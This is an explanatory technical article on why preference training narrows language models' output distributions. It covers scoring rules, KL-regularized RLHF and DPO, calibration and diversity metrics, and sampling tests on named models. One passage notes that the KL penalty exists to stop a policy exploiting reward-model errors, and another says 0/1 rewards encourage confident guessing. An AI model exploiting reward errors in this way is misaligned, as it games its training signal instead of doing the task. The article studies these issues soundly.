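# Why preference optimization narrows a language model's predictive distribution, and whether scoring rules can prevent it

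## What a predictive distribution is and how a model is trained after pretraining

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore lead to many different answers, and the model's *predictive distribution* for that prompt is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible answers. Different wordings often express the same answer, so *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) adds up the probabilities of all strings that share a meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" then count as the same answer.

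In pretraining, a language model learns to predict a very large body of text. In post-training, developers train it further to be an assistant that follows instructions. Since 2022, researchers have reported that post-training tends to concentrate the predictive distribution on a few answers, sometimes on a single one. *Narrowing*, which researchers often call mode collapse, is the concentration of a predictive distribution on fewer answers than the *target distribution* covers. The target distribution is the one the model ought to match.

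If 80% of people prefer answer A to a question and 20% prefer answer B, a model that answers like a random member of this population should give A in 80% of its samples. A narrowed model might give A in 99%. Its most common answer would still match the majority's preference, but it would almost never give the answer that 20% of people prefer.

The sampling *temperature* T changes the distribution without any training. It raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1, the distribution is unchanged. If a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 80% and 20%, T = 0.5 changes them to 94% and 6%, and T = 2 changes them to 67% and 33%. At T = 0, the model always picks the most likely token.

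### Why next-token prediction preserves frequencies

During pretraining, the penalty at each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so these penalties add up to minus the log probability of the text. This penalty is called the log loss, or cross-entropy.

The log loss is an example of a *scoring rule*, a function that assigns a number to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Some authors write scoring rules as rewards and others as penalties; in the penalty form, lower is better. Let q be the true distribution of outcomes and p the forecast. A scoring rule is *proper* if no forecast p has a lower expected penalty under q than q itself. It is *strictly proper* if every other forecast does worse. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) says that "honesty is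 the best policy" under a proper rule, because a forecaster who believes the distribution is q can do no better than to report it.

The two commonest strictly proper rules are the log score and the Brier score. For an outcome y they are

$$L(p,y) = -\ln p_y, \qquad B(p,y) = \sum_i (p_i - 1_{y=i})^2,$$

where the indicator equals 1 for the answer that occurred and 0 for the others. For a yes-or-no outcome, authors usually shorten the Brier score to (p − y)², with y equal to 1 or 0, which is half the sum above.

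The proof that the log score is strictly proper needs only one fact: ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Subtract the expected penalty of the honest forecast q from that of an arbitrary forecast p, summing over the outcomes that can occur:

$$\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} = -\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} \;\ge\; -\sum_i q_i\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}-1\right) = 1-\sum_i p_i \;\ge\; 0.$$

Equality requires p_i = q_i for every outcome that can occur, so q is the only optimum. The left-hand side is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of p from q, written D_KL(q‖p). It is the extra log loss from reporting p when the true distribution is q. For the yes-or-no Brier score, the extra penalty is (p − q)², as *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) derives.

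The running example gives a quick check. Answer A occurs with probability 0.8, and the forecaster reports some other number.

| Reported probability of A | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score | Expected zero–one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.592 | 0.200 | 0.2 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.160 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.640 | 0.183 | 0.2 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 0.200 | 0.2 |

The last column counts an error whenever the answer with the higher forecast probability does not occur. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives this zero–one loss as the standard example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of one half the forecast lies. Accuracy also ignores how far the forecast is from one half, so a model can move from 80% to 100% on answer A without changing its score on an accuracy benchmark.

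The log score is also more practical than the Brier score because it needs only the probability of the outcome that occurred, not the whole distribution. According to *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024), every proper rule that depends only on this probability is equivalent to the log score.

The optimum of next-token training is the distribution of the training text, which may not match the distribution of any population. If people who prefer B rarely write about it, a perfect predictor of the text will underestimate how many people prefer B. Real models do not reach this optimum, but Nakkiran and colleagues offer a weaker argument for why pretrained models still give sensible probabilities. Suppose a model puts 70% on its top answer across many questions and is right on 60% of them. Lowering the top answer's probability on those questions would reduce the model's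 log loss. They prove that a model's confidence matches its accuracy if and only if no such remapping of its probabilities would reduce its loss. They then assume, with partial theoretical support, that pretraining makes all the improvements that are easy to learn.

Their experiments fit the argument. In more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the *base* models (pretrained only), including small ones, had confidence close to their accuracy when they answered directly. Confidence did not match accuracy on mathematics when base models reasoned step by step before answering. This is consistent with the theory, which applies only if a model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing.

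### The stages of post-training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers can run these stages one after another, as in the recipe that *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** continues training on example responses with the ordinary prediction loss. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, using about 13,000 training prompts with responses written by hired labelers. The loss is still strictly proper, but its optimum now matches the distribution of these demonstrations. If 80% of them choose A, the optimal probability of A is 80%, and if the labelers' guidelines lead all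 of them to write A, it is 100%. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes over the data because human ratings kept improving, although the model matched held-out demonstrations best, as measured by the log score, after one pass.

**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** begins with comparisons. Labelers for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to give each response a number r that predicts their choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a labeler prefers A to B is

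$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If the labelers split 80/20, the reward gap that fits them is ln 4, about 1.39. The reward model itself trains with a log loss on the comparisons, so at this point the split survives, as a difference between two numbers. Such splits are normal: the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, or *policy*, to maximize

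$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}),$$

where x is the prompt, y a response sampled from the policy π, and π_ref the *reference policy*, normally the model as it stood after SFT. The weight β sets how strongly the KL penalty ties the two together. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to keep the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also credit it with maintaining diversity and preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers.

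The order of the two distributions in that penalty matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. Pretraining minimizes D_KL(data‖model), which is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that occurs in the data. The RLHF penalty is D_KL(trained policy‖reference policy), with the model being trained first. If the reference policy gives answer A 80% probability and answer B 20%, and the trained policy always answers A, the penalty is ln(1/0.8), about 0.22, before multiplication by β. The penalty for dropping answer B altogether is therefore modest and finite, and whether the policy drops it depends on the rewards and on β.

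**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** does without both the reward model and the sampling loop. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the RLHF objective implies a relation between rewards and policy, which lets them fit the policy directly to pairs of a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. The loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right),$$

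with σ the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger where the policy currently orders the pair wrongly. This is a log loss too, but on the outcome of a comparison. Lambert describes the contrast with SFT: fine-tuning pushes the model towards a particular text token by token, whereas preference training works on whole responses and on which of them is better. How often a model should give each response is not part of a labeler's judgement.

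**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)**, which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under this name, keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known solution of a mathematics problem. The reward is usually 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Many developers train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and scores each against the group's average. *DéjàQ* (2026) states the objective with a KL penalty, but some training runs omit the penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the 0/1 reward does not distinguish a lucky guess from a well-founded answer, or an admission of ignorance from an error, so it encourages confident guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) makes the same criticism of standard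 training and evaluation in general.

Preference training and RLVR do not apply a strictly proper score to the model's distribution over answers. Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that their theory gives no reason to expect the model's confidence to match its accuracy after these stages, though it does not rule out a match.

### When a narrow distribution is a fault

A narrow distribution is desirable for many questions. A sum has one right answer, and a model that gives it in 80% of samples is worse than one that always gives it. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A good model should be able to describe the misconception, but should not present it as true in half of its replies.

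In the running example, the correct output depends on the request. If asked which answer is more popular, the model should output A every time. If asked to play a random member of the population, it should output A in 80% of samples. If asked what share of people prefer A, it should output "80%" every time. In this last case, its *sampled distribution*, the frequencies of its answers over many repetitions, is concentrated on one answer, while its *stated distribution*, the probabilities it writes out, is correct.

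Narrowing can do harm in three separate ways. First, the model's answers can stop matching a population's answers. If a researcher drew 1,000 simulated respondents from the narrowed model above, about 10 would support B instead of 200.

Another casualty is *calibration*, the agreement between confidence and correctness. A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives 70% confidence, 70% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

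$$ECE = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{accuracy}_m - \mathrm{confidence}_m\,\bigr|,$$

where bin m holds n_m of the N answers. A model that is 95% confident throughout and right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0.15. Calibration concerns questions with a right answer, so it is a different matter from agreement with a population: that 80% of people prefer A does not make A correct with probability 0.8. It is also a weaker demand than strict propriety enforces, since a forecaster who always reports the long-run average is calibrated and tells nobody anything about the individual case.

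The remaining harm is a loss of variety. A request for a short story has a vast number of good answers and no official frequencies to match, but the user does not want the same story each time. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* describes a severe loss of variety after preference training, with outputs that start to sound alike and models that refuse to write poetry without rhyme. A model could recover its variety and still be far from 80/20 on the survey question, or be well calibrated on examinations and still write the same story every time.

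### First observations, 2022 and 2023

The term "mode collapse" became common for language models after *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post from the AI safety company Conjecture dated 8 November 2022. It compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version that followed instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same noncommittal reply each time, often with more than 99% probability on single tokens. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, whereas text-davinci-002 put far more on 97 than on other numbers. Other prompts changed which number was most likely, but that number usually had a probability between about 10% and 70%. Even when the prompt described a fair die, text-davinci-002 gave the highest number extra probability. A prompt that imitated a Python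 session produced a relatively flat distribution, so the model could still spread its probability.

Raising the temperature did not undo the effect. *Mysteries of mode collapse* reports little change at a temperature of 1.4 and increasingly incoherent text by 1.9. The running example suggests why. Bringing 99/1 back to 80/20 requires a temperature of about 3.3, and that temperature also applies to every other token, including those where only one continuation makes sense.

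The post first attributed the mode collapse to RLHF, but a later correction noted that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF. A March 2023 reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it on highly rated samples. The reply also tested text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. That model showed no preference for 97, and over four prompts the base model's distribution was not consistently the most spread out. The reply suggested that the KL penalty might keep an RLHF model closer to its starting point than plain fine-tuning does. Four prompts for random numbers are weak evidence, and a commenter objected that the spread over the next token can miss sameness in whole texts. The commenter cited an anecdote from the 2022 post about a model that OpenAI had over-trained on a reward for positive sentiment. Its stories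 ended at a wedding party whatever the prompt, though the wording leading there could vary.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published the same month, gave firmer evidence on calibration. OpenAI took a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, grouped the answer options by the probability the model assigned to them, and plotted how often each group was correct. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the match was significantly worse after post-training. On the multiple-choice parts of a separate set of exams, the base model and the RLHF model scored equally well on average, which suggests that post-training harmed the model's calibration more than its knowledge. OpenAI published no details of the training method, so the plots show that calibration worsened after pretraining but not which stage caused it.

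## Measuring how far a model has narrowed

A test for narrowing compares a model's answers with a known target distribution. The simplest prompts state the target, for example "answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%". Others ask for a uniform choice from a set, or ask a survey question for which a polling organization has published a real population's answers.

### Collecting the answers

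*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) sent each prompt 200 times at temperature 1, in separate calls. The calls have to be separate because models react to their earlier draws. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to jump away from the latest number when the prompt listed all previous draws. This brought the totals closer to uniform but made each draw depend on the ones before it.

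A parser then matches each reply to one of the allowed answers. Jang and colleagues drop replies that fit none of them. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, also drop these replies but report their rate. The rate matters because a model could match the target perfectly in 90% of its replies and produce unusable text in the other 10%.

The order of the options can also affect the result. Gu and colleagues asked a model to choose uniformly among left, right, up, down and fire, and it favoured "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, it favoured "left" and "right". For questions with two options, *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) averages the probabilities from both orders.

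Dierking and colleagues also distinguish a model's default answer from the answers it can give on request. They fine-tuned models towards one side of disagreements over values, such as individualism versus collectivism. With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all neutral questions, and as training continued they became less able to choose the other side when told to. A full test therefore needs both neutral prompts and prompts that request a particular side, because neutral prompts alone cannot show whether a model has lost the ability to give other answers or just has a narrow default.

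Base models often fail to follow an instruction given without examples, so Jang and colleagues first showed them three worked examples. They did this so that a failure to understand the task would not be mistaken for a failure to sample.

### Total variation distance and excess TV

The *total variation (TV) distance* between the measured shares p and the target q is

$$TV(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|.$$

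The total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If the model's probabilities for two answers are 99% and 1% and the target's are 80% and 20%, the distance is (0.19 + 0.19)/2 = 0.19. Unlike the KL divergence of the model from the target, it stays finite when an answer has positive probability under the model but zero probability under the target.

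TV distance does not show the direction of an error. Against an 80/20 target, a model that always answers A scores 0.20, and so does a model that answers 60/40, although only the first has narrowed. The share of the most common answer distinguishes them. The score also depends on the target. A model that always answers A scores 0.30 against a 70/30 target but 0.80 against a uniform target with five options.

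Even a perfect sampler, which draws exactly from the target, usually scores above zero, because 200 draws from an 80/20 distribution rarely split exactly 160 to 40. If each answer should come up at least several times, the expected distance after n draws is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[TV] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}\sum_i \sqrt{q_i(1-q_i)}.$$

For 200 draws, this gives 0.02 for the 80/20 target and 0.06 for five equally likely answers. For a random integer from 1 to 100, each number should come up only about twice, and the exact expectation is 0.27.

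Arabi and colleagues therefore report *excess TV*, the measured TV distance minus the distance expected of a perfect sampler with the same number of draws. They estimate the expected distance by repeatedly simulating n draws from the target and averaging the resulting distances. If the narrowed model answers A in 198 of 200 calls, its measured distance is 0.19, a perfect sampler's expected distance is 0.02, and the excess TV is 0.17. On the integers from 1 to 100, a measured distance of 0.19 would not be evidence of narrowing, because a perfect sampler's distance is usually larger.

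The correction slightly understates how far a badly narrowed model has narrowed. If a model's true split is 99/1, sampling errors cancel out on average, so the expected measurement is already the true value, 0.19, and the correction makes it too low. Excess TV is best for deciding whether a model differs from a perfect sampler at all, and the raw distance is worth reporting beside it.

A tester with access to a model's token probabilities can avoid sampling noise. Arabi and colleagues computed the exact distributions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, for 27 targets with at most 12 outcomes. The median TV distance from the target was 0.37, so the model's probabilities themselves were wrong.

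Gu and colleagues note that a model that reasons before it answers may choose a number during its reasoning, after which the token probabilities show only that it will repeat that choice. They therefore turned the reasoning off and read the probabilities of the first answer token. Asked for a random digit, Olmo 3 7B Think gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%, while its base model gave every digit between 6% and 14%. Their TV distances from uniform are 0.65 and 0.11, respectively.

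### Calibration error

For questions with a right answer, the tester can instead compute the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 95% confident on 60 of them and gets 80% of those right, and it is 60% confident on the other 40 and gets 55% of those right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

When answers are free text, the tester first has to work out how confident the model is. Nakkiran and colleagues draw 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and group those with the same meaning, usually using another language model. They take the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses mean "Paris", the model is 70% confident in Paris.

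ECE can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose a test has equal numbers of history and chemistry questions, and a model is 75% confident in every answer. If it gets 95% of the history questions and 55% of the chemistry questions right, its ECE is zero. ECE also doesn't measure how the model spreads probability over answers other than its first choice.

ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models reasoned step by step through grade-school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of the samples. These models had high ECE, but they were underconfident, which is the opposite of what narrowing would produce.

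Accuracy and calibration can move in opposite directions, so a test should report both. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7%, but also raised ECE by 13.1% and the Brier score by 6.5%. The chat template, the markup that separates the user's turns from the model's, added another 2.74% to ECE. A test without the template would therefore understate the calibration error that chatbot users encounter.

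### Measures of variety

For open-ended requests such as stories, researchers measure how much several responses to the same prompt differ. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras collected 16 responses per prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model family, and compared them in several ways.

**Embedding distance** uses a separate network to turn each response into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The score is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, averaged over all pairs of responses. It can miss disagreement, because arguments for and against the same law share a subject and much of their content. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also used a classifier that detects contradictions. On contested topics, it found contradictions between responses from the reasoning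 version of Olmo 3, although their embeddings had moved close together. The researchers could not tell whether the model was expressing several viewpoints or merely inconsistent.

**The effective number of distinct answers** is the exponential of the entropy, $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$. It is 2 for a 50/50 split, 1.65 for 80/20 and 1.06 for 99/1. The Vendi score extends this idea to free text, where responses can be partly alike. It builds a matrix of similarities between the responses, divides the matrix by the number of responses, and applies the same formula to its eigenvalues. Sixteen identical responses score 1, and sixteen unrelated ones score 16. Fifteen identical responses and one unrelated one score only 1.26, so the measure gives little weight to rare answers. In the Olmo 3 tests, the average score was about 3.4 for the base model and 1.8 after full post-training. The similarities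 are computed from embeddings, so any faults in the embeddings also affect the score.

**Distinct n-grams** are the different sequences of n tokens in a set of responses. Longer texts contain more of them, so Karouzos and colleagues divide the count by the count expected if the same total number of n-grams were drawn at random from the vocabulary. The measure detects repeated phrases, but a model can score well by wording the same idea in many ways.

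None of these measures shows how much variety is desirable. Nonsense can raise all three, and wrong answers to a mathematics problem also count as variety, so part of a decline may be the removal of errors. Karouzos and colleagues also point out that their measures detect narrowing but don't identify which perspectives a model has lost.

### Sampling tests on GPT-4o

Jang and colleagues ran their main tests on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Each prompt stated a target and asked for one answer.

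| Target stated in the prompt | Answers in 200 calls | TV distance |
|---|---|---|
| A 70%, B 30% | A 100% | 0.30 |
| "5" 70%, "4" 30% | "5" 100% | 0.30 |
| Three options, 50/30/20 | 98/2/1 (rounded) | 0.48 |
| "1" and "5" 50% each, never 2, 3 or 4 | "1" 100% | 0.50 |
| Five options, 40/30/15/10/5 | First option 100% | 0.60 |
| Uniform from 1 to 5 | One number 94% | 0.74 |

On each of the five structured targets (all but the uniform one), GPT-4o gave the same answer in at least 98% of calls. Its answers still depended on the instructions, and it used the stated odds to pick the best answer. In the fourth test it never gave one of the forbidden numbers, and when the researchers changed the first target to 30/70, it switched from always answering A to always answering B.

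Prompts for a random value gave similar results. GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of requests for an integer from 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% of requests for one from 1 to 10. Only 15 of the 100 integers appeared in 200 calls, whereas uniform sampling would produce about 87. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model answered 37 in 52% of calls.

Raising the temperature does not solve the problem. A logit is a model's raw score for a token, and the gap between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For the 70/30 target, the gap should be ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. GPT-4o's gap, computed from its token probabilities, was 14.75, making A more than two million times as likely as B. Sampling divides the gap by the temperature, so restoring 70/30 would require a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. The gap was 3.75 on the three-option target and more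 than 16 on the five-option one. Without the instruction to answer 70/30, the gap between A and B was only 6.5, so stating the odds made the distribution narrower.

Tests on other models gave similar results. Gu and colleagues raised the temperature as high as 10 but still didn't get acceptable samples, and many replies became unusable. Arabi and colleagues used the correct answer to choose the best temperature for each target, but this removed only 19% of the excess TV of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

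### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

On a second set of five targets, Jang and colleagues compared eight prompts that ask for one draw with two that ask for the whole distribution, either as a list of 20 draws or as probabilities. The single-draw prompts, including one that told the model its measured bias and one that gave it 20 example draws, had mean TV distances of 0.43 to 0.52. The whole-distribution prompts had a mean TV distance of 0.03.

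One of the drawing prompts told GPT-4o to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and convert it into an answer. For the 70/30 target, any number up to 0.7 meant A. The model's numbers ranged from 0.23 to 0.65, so it answered A every time. Converting the number is less of an obstacle. When Gu and colleagues supplied a random number in the prompt, the Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more parameters converted it into samples that passed statistical tests.

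The gap between 0.03 and 0.43 overstates the model's knowledge, because the prompts contained the target and the model only had to reproduce it. A list of 20 draws is also not a real sample, since GPT-4o arranged its lists in almost the same order each time. When the researchers asked for a list of one draw, the failure returned.

The survey test is more demanding because the model has to supply the distribution itself. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions with five-point answer scales from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. In one method, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different *personas*, each defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party. In the other, it estimated the population's answers in a single call. The mean TV distance from the real answers was 0.46 for the personas and 0.22 for the direct estimate. By the approximation above,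 chance accounts for at most about 0.08 of the persona figure, so most of the difference is real.

When GPT-4o answered 100 pairs of a persona and a question 50 times each, it gave the same answer every time for 57 of the pairs. A persona with six attributes stands for many people who would disagree, so its answers should vary more than those of one person, who might be that consistent. Matching the personas to each question's actual respondents did not reduce the distance, which was 0.48. Varying the phrasing and the order of the options from call to call reduced it from 0.46 to 0.36. A test with one fixed phrasing and option order therefore partly measures how the model responds to them.

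A stated distribution still needs checking against real data. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models for the probabilities that travellers would choose each of 300 American airports. Each model's top choices soon stabilized over repeated questions, but different models disagreed strongly, and Llama models of different sizes rarely shared the same five most likely destinations. Small models can also state a distribution inaccurately. Arabi and colleagues report a median TV distance of 0.71 from the target when Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct wrote out probabilities.

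### Tests of newer models

Jang and colleagues repeated the tests on five other instruction-tuned models. The last column shows the average TV distance for single draws over the second set of five targets.

| Model | Favourite integer from 1 to 100 | Its share of calls | Mean TV distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 0.47 |
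| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 0.39 |

GPT-5.4 had narrowed much less than GPT-4o, and its answers included 59 of the 100 integers. It was still far from a perfect sampler, which would score between about 0.02 and 0.06 on these targets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the answer 47 in all 200 calls. All five newer models could write a list of 20 draws that matched the target to within 0.05. The results do not show a steady improvement across the industry, but not every model has narrowed as severely as GPT-4o.

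Gu and colleagues ran goodness-of-fit tests on Qwen3 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. For every model and distribution they list, the probability that a perfect sampler would deviate from the target at least as much as the model did was below 10⁻⁴⁰. With enough draws, a model with even a trivial bias will fail such a test, so TV distance is better for judging the size of a bias.

Another of their experiments shows how narrowing can cause practical harm. They told Gemini models to protect four servers by inspecting one on each request, chosen uniformly at random. An attacker who knows the model's habits will attack the server it inspects least. If the model chooses uniformly, the attacker succeeds 75% of the time. Over 1,024 calls, the success rate would have been 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which almost never inspected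 one of the servers.

These results concern models without tools. A model that can run code can call a random number generator, but the generator's output also needs checking. In Gu and colleagues' setup, the generator started from the same state in each call and returned the same number, unless the model's code set a new starting value.

### Common errors

**Mismatched temperatures.** Comparing a base model at temperature 1 with a chat model at 0.6 mixes the effects of training and sampling. A temperature of 0.6 turns an 80/20 distribution into 91/9, a TV distance of 0.11 without any training. Many developers also recommend *top-p sampling*, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a set probability. With a limit of 95%, it removes an answer with a probability of 3% if the only alternative has 97%. Karouzos and colleagues avoided this mismatch by testing every model at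 0.6 with a top-p limit of 95%. Since the recommended temperature for the base model is 1, their scores probably understate its variety in normal use.

Testers can mistake varied wording for varied meaning. On a set of creative writing prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that the score for distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the fully trained reasoning version of Olmo 3, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A tester who counted only n-grams would have concluded that post-training made the stories more varied.

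Calibration is easy to measure on multiple-choice questions, because the model's whole answer is a single token (A, B, C or D) whose probability can be read directly. OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 used this format. But a test that uses only this format does not cover free text or answers that follow a chain of reasoning, so it would miss the underconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found in base models that reasoned first.

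## Working out which distribution a KL-regularized objective aims at

A model may narrow because its training failed or because the objective rewards narrowing. For RLHF, a developer can tell these cases apart with a calculation, since the objective has an exact solution that shows how narrow a perfectly trained model would be.

### The best policy for a given reward and penalty

Take a single prompt and write r(y) for the reward of response y. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy:

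$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}.$$

Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominators do not sum to one. Dividing them by their sum Z turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

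Substituting π* into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof. The result is much older than language models. Physicists call π* a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes.

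Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B 50% each, their rewards are ln 4 and 0, and β is 1. Then Z = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, and the optimal probability of A is 2/2.5, or 80%. The objective equals ln 2.5, about 0.92, for this policy, and 0.69 for both a policy that always answers A and one that stays at 50/50.

Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes nothing. An answer that has zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability, whatever its reward.

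Training software usually spreads the penalty over the tokens and adds the reward at the end of the response, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The penalty at each token is β times the difference between the two models' log probabilities for that token. These differences add up to the log ratio for the whole response, so spreading the penalty doesn't change the optimum.

### The odds rule

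In the ratio of two answers' probabilities, Z cancels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a share p of raters prefers A to B, the reward gap is ln(p/(1 − p)). Together these give the odds rule:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{ref}(A)}{\pi_{ref}(B)}\times\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The final odds are the preference odds raised to the power 1/β, times the reference odds. DPO has the same optimum when its comparisons cover all the answers and follow the Bradley–Terry model. The table applies the rule to a population in which 80% prefer A, so the preference odds are 4.

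| Reference probability of A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 80% | 99.9996% |
| 50% | 80% | 94.1% | 99.9999% |
| 80% | 94.1% | 98.5% | 99.99998% |

The optimum matches the raters' preferences when the reference is even and β = 1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that both conditions are needed for this to hold in general. The 80% in the top row is a coincidence, because with that row's reference and β, a 70/30 population would get 58/42.

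The bottom row is the most troubling because its reference policy is already correct, as it would be after SFT on representative demonstrations. Preference training at β = 1 then raises the probability from 80% to 94.1%, because the same opinion is counted twice, once in the reference odds of 4 and again in the preference odds of 4. Raising β reduces this shift, but no finite β eliminates it.

A small majority among raters can also become a large one in the model. If 51% of raters prefer A to B and the reference model gives both equal probability, the optimal probability of A is 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01. The rule also applies to each pair in a longer list. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a hypothetical survey on reducing income inequality in which four policies receive 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%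 support. If the rewards reproduce these shares and the reference model gives each policy equal probability, the most popular policy gets 99.996% at β = 0.1.

Real reference policies rarely assign similar probabilities to different responses. Xiao and colleagues drew random pairs of responses from two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared the probabilities within each pair. One response was usually far more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much less extreme. They suspect that differences in length partly explain the gap in probability, since each additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one.

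But these pairs were specific texts, and a long text can be improbable even if the model often gives the same answer in other words. The odds rule also holds for answers if every wording of an answer has the same reward. If the rewards differ, wordings with higher rewards get more weight, and the difference in weight grows as β falls.

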